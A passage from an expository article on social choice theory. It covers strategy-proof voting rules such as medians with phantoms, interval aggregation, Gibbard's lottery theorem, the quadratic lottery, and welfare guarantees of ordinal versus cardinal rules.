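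Translation equivariance excludes landmarks, but the designer still has to choose the directions of the axes. Suppose three people live at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0). If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same procedure selects the point that was (0.5, 0.5) in the original coordinates. The voters' preferences depend only on distance, so they give no reason to favour either pair of axes. Jia's theorem implies that, in two or more dimensions, no rule with the five properties commutes with every rotation.

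Jia also compares the total distance from the voters to the outcome with the smallest total that any point could achieve. In the example, the total from (0, 0) is 2 and the smallest possible is about 1.93, so the ratio is about 1.04. Gravin and Jia had proved in 2025 that this ratio never exceeds

√(6√3 − 8) ≈ 1.55

for the coordinate-wise median, whatever the number of voters or dimensions. They also found examples that approach this figure as the number of dimensions grows. On a line the ratio is always 1, because the median minimises total distance.

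Jia's 2026 paper proves that no anonymous strategy-proof rule has a better worst-case ratio than the coordinate-wise median for the same number of voters (at least three) and dimensions. The argument has three steps:

1. Shift all the reports a long way in a suitable direction, apply the rule and shift the outcome back. In the limit this removes any landmarks without making the worst case worse. With two voters on a line and a phantom at 0.5, for example, shifting the reports far upwards leaves the phantom below both, so the rule becomes the lower report.
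2. If the original rule were better than the median, the new one would have bounded individual influence. By the theorem, it would take an order statistic along each axis.
3. Reflecting an axis turns the k-th lowest value into the k-th highest. The outcomes of all the reflected rules are the corners of a box that contains the coordinate-wise median. Total distance is a convex function of the location, so at least one corner does no better than the median. The reflected rules all have the same worst-case ratio, so none of them can beat the median.

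Giving up anonymity can sometimes lower the worst-case ratio. With four voters in three or more dimensions, counting one voter's report twice gives a ratio of √2, or about 1.41, compared with at least 1.48 for the coordinate-wise median. For any fixed number of dimensions, this advantage disappears as the number of voters grows.

### Linked quantities and intervals

Taking a separate median for each quantity can produce an impossible result if the quantities depend on one another. Suppose three forecasters predict a firm's revenue, costs and profit as (10, 2, 8), (6, 5, 1) and (7, 6, 1). The medians are 7, 5 and 1, but revenue of 7 and costs of 5 give a profit of 2. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* proves that for many-sided problems of a kind it calls non-simple, no anonymous rule that accepts all profiles can be immune to manipulation, always consistent and pairwise neutral.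 Pairwise neutrality is a symmetry condition that, among quantiles, only the median meets.

Intervals are an easier case. When a group chooses the start and end times of a meeting, the only constraint is that it can't end before it starts. Taking the median of each time separately always satisfies this. If three people propose 9:00 to 12:00, 10:00 to 17:00 and 14:00 to 16:00, the median start is 10:00 and the median end is 16:00.

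In *Strategy-proof interval aggregation*, Yu (2026) assumes that people like an interval better when its start and end move towards those of their ideal interval. Among rules that use only the ideal intervals, the anonymous and strategy-proof ones are again medians, with n + 1 phantom intervals added to the reports. Yu also discusses endpoint rules, which Miller (2026) characterises. These rules take the start from the reported starts and the end from the reported ends, so they correspond to order statistics. Both endpoints of each of their phantoms are at ends of the scale.

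Every order statistic is efficient for single points on a line, but efficiency is harder to achieve for intervals. Yu proves that the median is the only efficient, anonymous and strategy-proof rule for intervals when the number of voters is odd, and that no such rule exists when the number is even.

The difficulty is that two people can both gain by trading an earlier start for a later end. Suppose one wants to meet from 9:00 to 19:00 and the other from 11:00 to 15:00, and the rule picks the earlier start and the earlier end, 9:00 to 15:00. If the first person cares mostly about the end and the second mostly about the start, both would prefer 10:00 to 17:00.

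When the number of voters is odd, no change to the median start and end would be acceptable to everybody. Suppose somebody proposes a later start and a later end. A majority want to start no later than the median start, and a majority want to end no later than the median end. Two majorities must share at least one voter, who would be worse off on both counts. The same reasoning applies to any other combination of changes.

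Strategy-proofness rules out only lies by one person acting alone, so two voters can still gain at a third's expense. If the third person wants 9:00 to 15:00, the medians give that result when all three report truthfully. But if the other two both report 10:00 to 17:00, they get it, and both are better off. On a line, groups cannot manipulate the median in this way.

### If preferences are not single-peaked

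Real voters may not have single-peaked preferences. In a vote on low, medium or high spending on state schools, a parent might want high spending most but prefer low to medium, because with medium spending the family would pay for a private school as well as higher taxes. If the other two voters report low and medium, the median is medium when the parent honestly reports high, but low when the parent reports low, so the median rule is no longer strategy-proof.

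To lie without risk, the parent needs to know how the others will vote. Yoshimura (2026), in *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules*, calls a voter's false report safe if, given the reports the voter knows, it never gives that voter a worse outcome than honesty, whatever the remaining voters report. A safe manipulation must also give a better outcome in at least one case. Yoshimura asks how many other reports a voter must know before a safe manipulation is possible.

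Under the median, the parent must know both other reports. If the parent knows only that one voter will report medium, reporting low instead of high is a gamble. If the last voter reports low, the outcome is low instead of medium, but if the last voter reports high, the outcome is medium instead of high.

If both phantoms are now at medium, medium wins unless all three voters want less or all three want more. A single low report therefore makes high spending impossible. If the parent knows that another voter will report low, reporting low too gives low if the last voter does the same and medium otherwise, so knowing one report is enough for the parent to report low without risking a worse result.

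For a finite list of at least three alternatives and a median with n − 1 phantoms, Yoshimura proves that the number of reports a voter must know is

1 + min(ℓ, r),

where ℓ and r are the numbers of phantoms at the left and right ends. With three voters this gives 2 for the median, and 1 when both phantoms are at medium. It also gives 1 for the lowest report, which has no phantom at the right end. Phantoms at the ends therefore help only if they are balanced. With an odd number of voters, the ordinary median requires (n + 1)/2 known reports, more than any other rule in this family.

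This measure suits cautious voters who know some ballots for certain and nothing about the rest. A voter with a good opinion poll might accept a small risk and lie with less information. Arribillaga and Massó instead compare rules by which preferences could ever give a voter a reason to lie, and by that standard the median is among the most manipulable of these rules. Whatever one voter reports, the median can still fall anywhere on the scale. This creates more situations in which a lie could help, but a voter needs to know more to exploit them safely.

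## Do lotteries let a strategy-proof rule use strength of preference?

A strategy-proof rule can use strength of preference if its result is a lottery, but then it cannot guarantee that an alternative wins whenever it is everybody's favourite. Two voters with the same ranking can prefer different lotteries, as we saw with the choice between b for certain and a coin toss between a and c. A rule can therefore give these voters different lotteries without either having a reason to lie.

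### Lotteries based on rankings

In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studied rules that collect strict rankings and return a lottery. A ranking doesn't determine how a voter compares lotteries, so Gibbard calls a rule strategy-proof only if no voter can gain from a false ranking, whatever utilities are consistent with their true ranking. For every k, an honest ballot must therefore give the voter's top k alternatives at least as much total probability as any other ballot would. Otherwise, a voter who valued those k alternatives at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0 would gain by lying.

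It follows that swapping two neighbours on a ballot can change only the probabilities of those two. Compare the ballots abcd and acbd. Both rank a first and have a, b and c as the top three. Neither ballot may give a higher probability to a, or to the top three together, because a voter with the other ranking would then gain by switching. So only b and c can exchange probability.

Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule of this kind chooses at random, with fixed probabilities, among rules that are either unilateral or duple. A unilateral rule depends on only one voter's ballot, and a duple rule allows only two fixed alternatives to win. For example, drawing a ballot at random and electing its top alternative is a mixture of unilateral rules. Drawing two alternatives at random and holding a majority vote between them is a mixture of duple rules.

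Gibbard thought all such mixtures were "grossly defective" ways for a community to decide, but *Truthful approximations to range voting* mentions that the economist Salvador Barberà considered many of them reasonable. One mixture is a strategy-proof version of the Borda count. It draws a ballot and two alternatives at random, and elects whichever of the two is higher on that ballot. Each alternative wins with probability proportional to its Borda points, so in the three-voter election a wins with probability 5/9 and b with 4/9. If voter 3 lies as before by moving a below c, a probability of 1/9 moves from a to c, voter 3's least preferred alternative, and b's probability stays the same.

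The theorem requires strict rankings. If voters can express indifference, a rule can let one voter choose a set of favourites and a second voter choose from that set. This rule is strategy-proof, but Gibbard shows that it isn't a mixture of unilateral and duple rules.

### Why unanimity leads to random dictatorship

A random dictatorship gives each voter a fixed probability of being drawn and elects the favourite of whoever is drawn. The probabilities may differ between voters.

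Suppose there are at least three alternatives, and a strategy-proof rule based on rankings never elects an alternative if everybody prefers some other one. The mixture can't include a duple rule for x and y, because that rule would elect x or y even when everybody preferred z to both. It also can't include a unilateral rule that sometimes doesn't elect its voter's favourite, because everybody else might have the same favourite. Only dictatorships remain, so the rule is a random dictatorship. Gibbard credits this corollary to Hugo Sonnenschein.

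Random dictatorship can still produce a lottery that every voter likes less than some other outcome. If two voters have utilities of (10, 8, 0) and (0, 8, 10) for a, b and c, letting one of them decide, chosen with equal probability, gives each an expected utility of 5. Both would prefer b for certain, which gives them 8. Gibbard proves that a strategy-proof rule based on rankings can avoid every such case only if it is an ordinary dictatorship.

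Aanund Hylland showed in a 1980 working paper that asking for utilities doesn't avoid this if the rule must respect unanimity, meaning that an alternative is certain to win if it is every voter's favourite. If there are at least three alternatives, all strict rankings are allowed and utilities are on a scale from 0 to 1, every strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity is a random dictatorship. Ehlers and colleagues list several later papers on the question, including one in which Shasikanta Nandeibam proved a weaker version of the result without fixing the scale.

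Random dictatorship is ordinal, so a strategy-proof rule that uses strength of preference must violate unanimity. It must sometimes give another option a chance of winning even when all voters have the same favourite.

### A choice between two lotteries

With one voter, a strategy-proof rule works like a menu of lotteries. The voter reports utilities, and the rule returns whichever lottery on the menu has the highest expected utility according to the report. With several voters, the other ballots determine each voter's menu.

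Ehlers and colleagues give an example with two lotteries. Suppose an organiser knows that a voter ranks a first, b second and c third, but not how strongly the voter prefers one to another. The menu consists of (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) and (0, 3/4, 1/4), where the numbers are the probabilities of a, b and c. The expected utility of the lottery (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) exceeds that of (0, 3/4, 1/4) by

¼ × [(u(a) − u(b)) − (u(b) − u(c))].

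The voter therefore prefers (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) if the gap between a and b is bigger than the gap between b and c, and (0, 3/4, 1/4) if it is smaller.

| Utilities | Value of (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | Value of (0, 3/4, 1/4) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 8, 0) | 4.5 | 6 | (0, 3/4, 1/4) |
| (10, 1, 0) | 2.75 | 0.75 | (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) |

The rule is cardinal because the two voters have the same ranking but get different lotteries. It is strategy-proof because an honest report always produces the lottery the voter would have chosen.

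But this works only because the organiser knows the ranking. If the rule took the ranking from the voter's report, a voter due to receive (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) could claim to like c best and a least, which would raise a's probability to 1/2. A neutral rule therefore has to give better-ranked alternatives at least as much probability as worse-ranked ones. For example, the menu could consist of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), with the probabilities listed from the voter's best alternative to the worst. If the best alternative is worth 1, the middle one t and the worst 0, the lotteries are worth 0.6 + 0.2t and 0.5 + 0.5t, so the voter prefers the second when t is more than 1/3.

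### The quadratic lottery

A longer menu can respond to every change in t. Xavier Freixas introduced the quadratic lottery for three alternatives in 1984, and Feige and Tennenholtz (2011), in *Responsive Lotteries*, developed the idea further. If the voter reports that the middle alternative is worth α on the scale from 0 to 1, the probabilities, as given in *Truthful approximations to range voting*, are

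- best: (4 − α²)/6
- middle: (1 + 2α)/6
- worst: (1 − α)²/6.

| α | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 0.1 | 66.5% | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 33.3% | 4.2% |
| 0.8 | 56.0% | 43.3% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

If the middle alternative is really worth t, reporting α gives an expected utility of

(4 − α² + t + 2tα)/6 = (4 + t + t²)/6 − (t − α)²/6.

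The last term is what the voter loses by lying, which is zero only if α = t. A false ranking doesn't help either, because the probabilities never increase from best to worst.

The voter does best by setting α to t, the honest value. When the voter raises α slightly, the best alternative loses α percentage points and the worst loses 1 − α for each point that the middle alternative gains. For each such point, the voter gains t from the middle alternative and loses α from the best one, so raising α benefits the voter until it reaches t.

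With several voters, we can draw one at random and apply the quadratic lottery to that voter's ballot. In the three-voter election, a and b each have about a 47.5 per cent chance of winning, and c has about 5 per cent. Under score voting, voter 1 gains by lowering b's score from 8 to 1. Under the lottery, the same lie raises a's probability to 51 per cent, but it also raises c's to 9.2 per cent and lowers b's to 39.7 per cent, so voter 1's expected utility drops from 8.55 to 8.28.

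Feige and Tennenholtz require honesty to be a voter's only best report, apart from changes in the unit and zero point of the utility scale. This is stronger than strategy-proofness. A rule that always gives one voter their favourite is strategy-proof, but that voter can report any utilities with the same favourite and get the same result.

Their spherical lottery works for any number of alternatives. We represent each lottery as a point whose coordinates are its probabilities. The menu is the surface of the largest ball that is centred on the equal-probability lottery and contains no point with a negative probability. The voter's utilities determine a direction, and the rule returns the point on the surface that lies furthest in that direction. Because the surface is curved, exactly one point lies furthest in each direction, and different directions give different points.

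To learn a voter's utilities this way, the rule must often elect an alternative other than the voter's favourite. With m alternatives, none can win with probability above 2/m, so with ten alternatives the favourite wins at most a fifth of the time. The rule could instead elect the favourite 99 per cent of the time and use the spherical lottery otherwise. An honest report would still be the voter's only best one, but lying would reduce their expected utility by only a hundredth as much as before.

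### Two meanings of "ordinal"

The quadratic lottery uses only part of the information in a voter's numbers. It treats (10, 8, 0) and (20, 16, 0) alike because α is 0.8 in both cases. Ehlers and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of ordinality. Let f(u) be the lottery that results when one voter reports u and the other voters' ballots are fixed.

- f is vNM-ordinal if f(αu + β) = f(u) for every α > 0 and every β. (The name refers to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who developed expected utility theory.)
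- f is strongly ordinal if f(u) = f(u′) whenever u and u′ give the same ranking.

A vNM-ordinal rule doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of a voter's scale, which don't affect how the voter compares lotteries. A strongly ordinal rule depends only on the ranking, which is what "ordinal" has meant so far. The quadratic lottery is vNM-ordinal but not strongly ordinal.

The paper also uses two continuity conditions, which apply only to changes in utilities that preserve the voter's ranking. Cone continuity means that the lottery never jumps when the utilities change gradually. Uniform cone continuity means that, for any limit on how much the lottery may change, there is a single distance such that changing the utilities by less than that distance, from any starting point, keeps the lottery's change within the limit. Ehlers and colleagues prove the following results.

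| Assumptions about the rule | What the rule must ignore |
|---|---|
| Strategy-proof | Unit and zero point, except for a negligible set of utility functions |
| Strategy-proof and cone continuous | Unit and zero point, always |
| Strategy-proof and uniformly cone continuous | Everything except the ranking |

The results hold for any set of possible strict rankings, such as the set of single-peaked rankings, as long as every positive utility function that fits a possible ranking is also possible.

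With two alternatives, strategy-proofness implies strong ordinality without any continuity condition. Every voter who prefers a to b wants a to have the highest possible probability, so two such voters would choose the same lottery from any menu. The homeowners' association therefore can't use a lottery to learn how much the renovation matters to each member.

### Why the unit and zero point drop out

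Let U(u) be the expected utility of a voter with utilities u who reports honestly. By strategy-proofness, U(u) is the highest expected utility, under u, of any lottery on the menu. Each lottery's expected utility is linear in u, and the maximum of linear functions is convex, so U is convex. Where U is differentiable, its slope in the direction of each alternative is the probability that the alternative wins. For example, if b wins with probability 0.4, raising the voter's utility for b by a tiny amount raises U by 0.4 times that amount.

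Changing the unit and zero point doesn't change which lottery is best, so

U(αu + β) = αU(u) + β.

Adding a small amount δ to one alternative's utility on the new scale is the same as adding δ/α on the old one. Since U is also multiplied by α, the slope stays the same, and so does the lottery.

A convex function has a slope everywhere except at its kinks, which form a set of measure zero. At a kink the voter is indifferent between two or more lotteries, and the rule can use the scale to choose between them. In the earlier example, (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0) both make the voter indifferent between (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) and (0, 3/4, 1/4). The rule could return (0, 3/4, 1/4) for (2, 1, 0) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) for (1, 0.5, 0) without giving the voter a reason to lie. Cone continuity excludes this, because we can approach any kink through points where U has a slope.

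Changing one voter's utilities at a time extends the argument to many voters, as it did without lotteries. This is enough for voting, where everybody faces the same lottery. When each person receives something different, such as a school place, Ehlers and colleagues must also assume that nobody can change what others receive without changing their own assignment.

The theorem gives a quick test for manipulability. Suppose each alternative wins with probability proportional to its total score. This rule is continuous but depends on each voter's unit, so it can't be strategy-proof. In the three-voter election, voter 1's expected utility is 8.44 when everyone scores honestly. If the ballot has no upper limit, voter 1 can raise it to 8.62 by reporting (20, 16, 0) instead of (10, 8, 0).

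### Is uniform continuity a reasonable requirement?

Uniform continuity matters when all the voter's utilities are close to zero. A vNM-ordinal rule gives the same lottery for (10, 8, 0) as for (0.010, 0.008, 0), and the same lottery for (10, 1, 0) as for (0.010, 0.001, 0). The two small utility functions differ by only 0.007, and we can make the difference as small as we like by shrinking them further, without changing either lottery. Uniform continuity therefore requires the lotteries for (10, 8, 0) and (10, 1, 0) to be equal. The same argument works for any two utility functions with the same ranking.

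Ehlers and colleagues consider it unattractive for a rule to fail the condition, because a tiny mistake in reporting small utilities can then change the lottery greatly. Their argument is most convincing when utility has a natural unit. Suppose residents choose where to build a clinic, and their utilities are the minutes of travel they would save. Someone who would save only a few seconds at any site could shift the lottery considerably by misjudging those seconds. The mistake would hardly matter to that person but could leave other residents with much longer trips.

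The requirement is hard to defend if utility has no natural unit. The utilities (10, 8, 0) and (0.010, 0.008, 0) then describe the same preferences, so the distance between two utility functions has no meaning. If the ballot asks voters to score their favourite alternative 1 and their least favourite 0, no voter's utilities can all be close to zero. The quadratic lottery is uniformly continuous on this scale and still uses strength of preference.

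The condition also allows small mistakes to have large effects, because the lottery can jump when the ranking changes. Under random dictatorship, a voter who reports (0.001, 0.002, 0) instead of (0.002, 0.001, 0) moves their whole share of the probability from a to b. The theorem with cone continuity is therefore the more useful of the two for voting. It excludes rules that depend on a voter's unit but allows the quadratic lottery.

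*Continuous Cardinal Incentive Compatible Mechanisms are Ordinal* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2014), an earlier draft, describes a family of rules that are vNM-ordinal but not strongly ordinal. Each rule fixes a convex set of lotteries, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members, and always returns one voter's favourite lottery in the set. The draft calls these rules cone continuous, which is true if the set is round, like Feige and Tennenholtz's ball, but not for every convex set. For example, the straight line between (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) and (0, 3/4, 1/4) is convex, but the voter's favourite point on it jumps from one end to the other as b becomes more attractive.

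### Rules that rely on voters' beliefs

A rule is Bayesian incentive compatible if each voter maximises their expected utility by voting honestly, given their beliefs about the others and assuming the others vote honestly. This is weaker than strategy-proofness, because a lie may help in some cases as long as it doesn't help on average.

Ehlers and colleagues extend their results to such rules by replacing each alternative's probability with its interim probability, which is its average probability over the reports the voter thinks the others might make. If a voter's interim probabilities are continuous within each ranking, they can't depend on the unit or zero point of that voter's scale. If they are uniformly continuous, they can depend only on the voter's ranking. The theorem makes no assumptions about beliefs.

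These results restrict only the averages. Suppose two voters' values for their middle alternatives, α₁ and α₂, are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A rule elects a if the fractional part of α₁ + α₂ is below 1/2, and b otherwise. Whatever either voter reports, a wins with probability 1/2 on average over the other voter's values. These interim probabilities are constant, so neither voter can gain by lying, even though the winner depends on the intensities. This rule is useless, but other rules in this larger class can improve on ordinal ones, as the next section explains.

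Choosing the alternative with the highest total utility is not Bayesian incentive compatible under mild assumptions. Ehlers and colleagues assume that a voter's beliefs about the others' utilities don't depend on the voter's own utilities and rule out no combination of the others' utilities. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 10, and a voter values a at 5 and everything else at almost 0. If the voter doubles these numbers, a can win despite trailing by nearly 10 points among the other voters, instead of nearly 5. This raises a's interim probability, which is its chance of winning given the voter's report and beliefs. The interim probabilities are continuous but depend on the unit of utility, so some voter can gain by lying. Giving voters different weights doesn't help unless only one voter has any weight.

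### How much total utility can a strategy-proof lottery guarantee?

*Truthful approximations to range voting* sets each voter's utility to 1 for their favourite alternative and 0 for their least preferred. A rule's guarantee is the lowest ratio, across all possible elections, of its expected total utility to the highest total utility of any alternative.

With lotteries, we can make any strategy-proof rule anonymous and neutral. We shuffle the names of the voters and alternatives at random, apply the rule, and then restore the names of the alternatives. The new rule is still strategy-proof, and its guarantee is no lower.

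The guarantees below apply to large electorates with m alternatives, and most ignore constant factors.

| Rule | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Majority vote between two random alternatives | 1/m² |
| Random alternative | 1/m |
| Random voter's favourite | 1/m |
| Random alternative with probability 3/4; otherwise a random choice from a random voter's top √m | at least 0.37/m^(3/4) |
| Random voter's favourite with probability 1/2; otherwise a random choice from a random voter's top m^(1/3) | 1/m^(2/3) |

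Lee proved the guarantee in the last row in *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (2013, revised 2019). Choosing from among a voter's top candidates helps because a good compromise may be nobody's favourite.

Apart from a constant factor, no ordinal strategy-proof rule can do better than 1/m^(2/3). Neither can any rule that draws one voter and uses only that voter's ballot, even if it is cardinal. An example with 1,001 alternatives, one of which is a compromise, z, shows why. Each of 1,000 voters values a different alternative other than z at 1 and everything else at almost 0, and ranks z last. Another 100 voters each value ten alternatives at almost 1, with no overlap between their lists, and value z only slightly less. The total value is about 100 for z and about 2 for every other alternative.

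A neutral, strategy-proof rule that uses one voter's ballot can't give z a higher probability than an alternative the voter prefers, because the voter would then swap the two on the ballot. If the rule draws one of the 100 voters who like z, ten alternatives rank above z, so z wins with probability at most 1/11. If it draws any other voter, the probability is at most 1/1,001. Overall, z wins less than 1 per cent of the time, so the expected total is below 3, out of a possible 100. Choosing between two random alternatives is no better, since z is in the pair only about 0.2 per cent of the time. By Gibbard's theorem, these cases cover every ordinal strategy-proof rule.

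The limit doesn't apply to cardinal rules that combine several voters' intensities, so Lee's claim to have settled the question for all strategy-proof rules with cardinal preferences is too broad.

A weaker limit applies to every strategy-proof rule. *Truthful approximations to range voting* proves that none can guarantee 94 per cent of the highest total, using this election:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
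| Voter 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |

To reach 94 per cent of 2.3, a rule must elect A with probability at least 0.54. Voter 1's expected utility is then at most 0.54 × 0.7 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.838. Now suppose voter 1 reports a value of almost 0 for A. The totals become about 1.6, 2 and 1, and the rule must reach 94 per cent of 2. If p, q and r are the new probabilities of A, B and C, then

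1.6p + 2q + r ≥ 1.88.

The lie must not benefit voter 1, so 0.7p + q ≤ 0.838. Subtracting this from the first inequality gives 0.9p + q + r ≥ 1.042, which is impossible because p, q and r add up to 1.

### Three alternatives

With three alternatives and many voters, *Truthful approximations to range voting* shows that some cardinal rules have a better guarantee than any ordinal one.

| Strategy-proof rules considered | Best possible guarantee |
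|---|---|
| Ordinal, using one random voter's ballot | between 0.610 and 0.611 |
| All ordinal rules | between 0.616 and 0.641 |
| Ordinal or cardinal, using one random voter's ballot | between 0.660 and 0.750 |

The cardinal rule that guarantees 0.660 elects a random voter's favourite with probability 0.29 and uses the quadratic lottery with probability 0.71. The quadratic lottery alone guarantees about 0.618, below the 0.641 limit for ordinal rules.

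An election with three voters shows how intensities help. The voters rank the alternatives abc, bca and cab. An anonymous and neutral ordinal rule must choose each alternative with probability 1/3, because renaming the alternatives can turn the ballots into one another. Suppose the first two voters value their middle alternatives at almost 0, and the third values a at almost 1. The values then total about 2 for a and 1 each for b and c, so the ordinal rule achieves an expected total of about 4/3, or 67 per cent of the maximum. The quadratic lottery chooses a with probability 4/9 and b and c with probability 5/18 each, which raises the expected total to about 13/9, or 72 per cent.

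The limit of 0.750 can be seen with two voters, one whose favourite is b and one whose favourite is c, who both value a at almost 1. A neutral, strategy-proof rule that uses one ballot can't make a more likely to win than that voter's favourite, so a wins at most half the time. The other alternatives each have a total value of 1, compared with almost 2 for a, so the expected total is at most 1.5 out of 2, or 0.750.

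The proven advantage of cardinal rules is small, at least 0.660 against at most 0.641 for ordinal rules. These figures describe worst cases, so we can't infer from them which rule does better in a typical election.

### A different scale and almost strategy-proof rules

In *On the Welfare of Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, Bhaskar and Ghosh (2018) assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1. They measure a rule by its distortion, the highest possible total utility divided by the rule's expected total, again in the worst case. Every strategy-proof rule, ordinal or cardinal, has a distortion of at least order √m. Some ordinal strategy-proof rules achieve order √(m log m), so cardinal ballots can reduce the worst-case distortion by at most a factor of order √(log m). If the rule must respect unanimity, the distortion is at least of order m.

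They also construct a family of cardinal strategy-proof rules, called randomized hyperspherical mechanisms, with a distortion of order √(m log m). Under these rules, unlike any ordinal strategy-proof rule, moving an alternative up a ballot can lower its probability of winning, and changes lower down the ballot can affect the probabilities of the alternatives at the top.

A group can do much better if it tolerates a small incentive to lie. Bhaskar and Ghosh give a rule with a distortion close to 1, in which a parameter δ between 0 and 1 limits how far the rule departs from strategy-proofness. The exponential mechanism, a standard method from computer science, shows why this is possible. With utilities back on the scale from 0 to 1, it elects each alternative x with probability proportional to e^(εW(x)), where W(x) is its total score and ε is a small positive number. One voter can change each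 total by at most 1, so no probability can grow by more than a factor of e^(2ε), and a voter can gain at most e^(2ε) − 1 by lying.

With many voters, the rule strongly favours the alternative with the highest total even when ε is small. The expected total falls short of the maximum by at most (ln m)/ε. Suppose there are 10,000 voters, three alternatives and ε = 0.01. A voter can then gain at most about 0.02 by lying, on a scale where their best and worst alternatives differ by 1. The highest total is at least 3,333, because every voter gives 1 to some alternative, and the expected shortfall is at most 110. If everybody reports honestly, the expected total is therefore more than 96 per cent of the highest total, a share that no strategy-proof rule can guarantee.

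Bhaskar and Ghosh also study what happens if the group elects the alternative with the highest reported total and voters can exaggerate. In an equilibrium, no voter can gain by changing only their own ballot. The distortion has no upper limit in some equilibria, but it is close to 1 in those that voters reach through what Bhaskar and Ghosh call natural dynamics.

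## How much welfare is lost by using only rankings?

A good ordinal rule may lose very little on average. In a simple model with two voters, the Borda count achieves about 97 per cent of the highest possible total utility. In the worst case the loss can be large, and it grows with the number of alternatives unless we restrict the utilities further. All such figures assume that we can add up different people's utilities, and the size of the loss depends on how we put voters on a common scale.

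### The best ordinal rule on average

Average welfare depends on how likely different utilities are. Kim assumes that each voter's utilities are independent of the others' and run from 0 for the last choice to 1 for the favourite. The alternatives are symmetric in advance, so every ranking is equally likely, and the value of a second choice doesn't depend on which alternative it is. The rule must be Bayesian incentive compatible, meaning that an honest ballot is best for a voter on average if the others are honest.

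The ordinal rule with the highest expected total utility scores each alternative on a ballot by the average utility of an alternative ranked in that place. If second choices among three alternatives are worth 1/2 on average, the scores are 1, 1/2 and 0, which is the Borda count; the middle score rises to 2/3 if second choices are worth that much. An ordinal rule is efficient in Kim's sense if no other ordinal rule gives every voter a higher expected utility. The efficient rules are the scoring rules of this kind, possibly with different weights for different voters.

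Kim proves that essentially all of them are Bayesian incentive compatible. Voter 3 could manipulate the Borda count in our earlier example because they knew the other ballots. A voter who knows only that the alternatives are symmetric has no reason to expect any particular one to be ahead. For this voter, an alternative's chance of winning depends only on its place on their ballot, and is highest for first place and lowest for last, so they do best by ranking the alternatives honestly. The word "essentially" is needed because an arbitrary tie-breaking order can spoil the symmetry. Averaging over all renamings of the alternatives restores it without changing anyone's expected utility.

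Honest voting may no longer be a voter's best strategy if some alternatives are known to be popular. Suppose there are two voters, and voter 2 almost certainly ranks b and c above a. Voter 1 ranks the alternatives abc and likes b almost as much as a. If voter 2 submits cba, an honest Borda ballot from voter 1 produces a three-way tie, which c may win. If voter 1 submits bac instead, b wins.

Kim's 2013 draft calls the efficient rules ex ante Pareto efficient, while Kim's 2017 abstract calls them "ex-post Pareto efficient". The result needs a stronger condition than never electing an alternative when everybody prefers another. With three voters, for example, a rule could meet that condition by electing the alternative voter 1 likes least among those to which nothing else is unanimously preferred. Voter 1 would then gain by reversing the ranking on their ballot.

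### A cardinal rule that does better

Kim's example of a better rule has two voters and three alternatives, with the value of each voter's second choice uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each voter submits a ranking and reports whether their second choice is worth at least 1/√2, or about 0.71. Favourites get 1 point and last choices get 0. A second choice gets about 0.85 points if the voter reports that it meets the threshold and about 0.35 if not, which are the average values in the two ranges. The alternative with the most points wins, and a random draw breaks ties.

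If the other voter is honest, the two reports give a voter's alternatives these chances of winning:

| Report | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 66.7% | 27.4% | 5.9% |
| High | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0.0% |

Reporting "high" lowers the favourite's chance of winning by 14.2 percentage points and raises the second choice's by 20.1, so it benefits a voter exactly when the second choice is worth more than 14.2/20.1, or about 0.71. This is also the cut-off for "high", so every voter does best by answering honestly.

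The expected total utilities of several rules are:

| Rule | Expected total | Share of the highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Random alternative | 1.000 | 61.0% |
| Plurality | 1.500 | 91.5% |
| Borda | 1.583 | 96.6% |
| Kim's cardinal rule | 1.625 | 99.2% |
| Highest total, with all utilities known | 1.639 | 100.0% |

Kim's rule recovers three-quarters of the welfare that the Borda count loses. The gain comes from two kinds of disagreement. If the ballots are abc and bac, Borda ties a and b and picks between them at random, while Kim's rule can choose the favourite of the voter with the stronger preference. If the ballots are abc and cba, Borda gives all three alternatives the same score, while Kim's rule elects the compromise, b, unless both voters report a low value for it.

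The general theorem applies when there are at least three alternatives and five or more voters whose utilities follow the same distribution. It also holds for two or four voters if a second choice is worth, on average, no more than the midpoint between a first and a third choice. With three alternatives, the rule is always what Roger Myerson calls an (A, B)-scoring rule, in which each voter chooses to give their second choice either A or B points. Plurality is the case (0, 0), Borda is (1/2, 1/2) and approval voting is (0, 1).

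To find the cut-off, Kim considers a voter whose value for their second choice equals the cut-off. This voter prefers to report "low" if the cut-off is near 0 and "high" if it is near 1. At some cut-off in between, the voter is either indifferent or switches abruptly from preferring one report to preferring the other. If the preference switches abruptly, mixing two ways of breaking ties makes the voter indifferent.

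The theorem doesn't establish how large the gain is. With more than three alternatives, the gain guaranteed by the proof can be tiny, because Kim's construction uses intensities only if all voters have the same three alternatives at the top. Otherwise, it applies the best ordinal rule. With five voters and four alternatives, all the voters share the same top three in only one of every 256 elections.

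Kim's rule is consistent with the theorem that sufficiently continuous rules must be ordinal, because it is not continuous enough for the theorem to apply. A voter's chances jump at the cut-off, so two voters whose second choices are worth 0.70 and 0.71 to them face quite different lotteries.

The comparison also avoids the difficulty of adding different people's utilities. Since the voters' utilities follow the same distribution, an anonymous rule gives every voter the same expected utility before they learn their own preferences. A higher expected total therefore means a higher expected utility for each voter at that stage. Kim shows that some anonymous cardinal rule improves on every anonymous ordinal rule in this way.

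### Two alternatives

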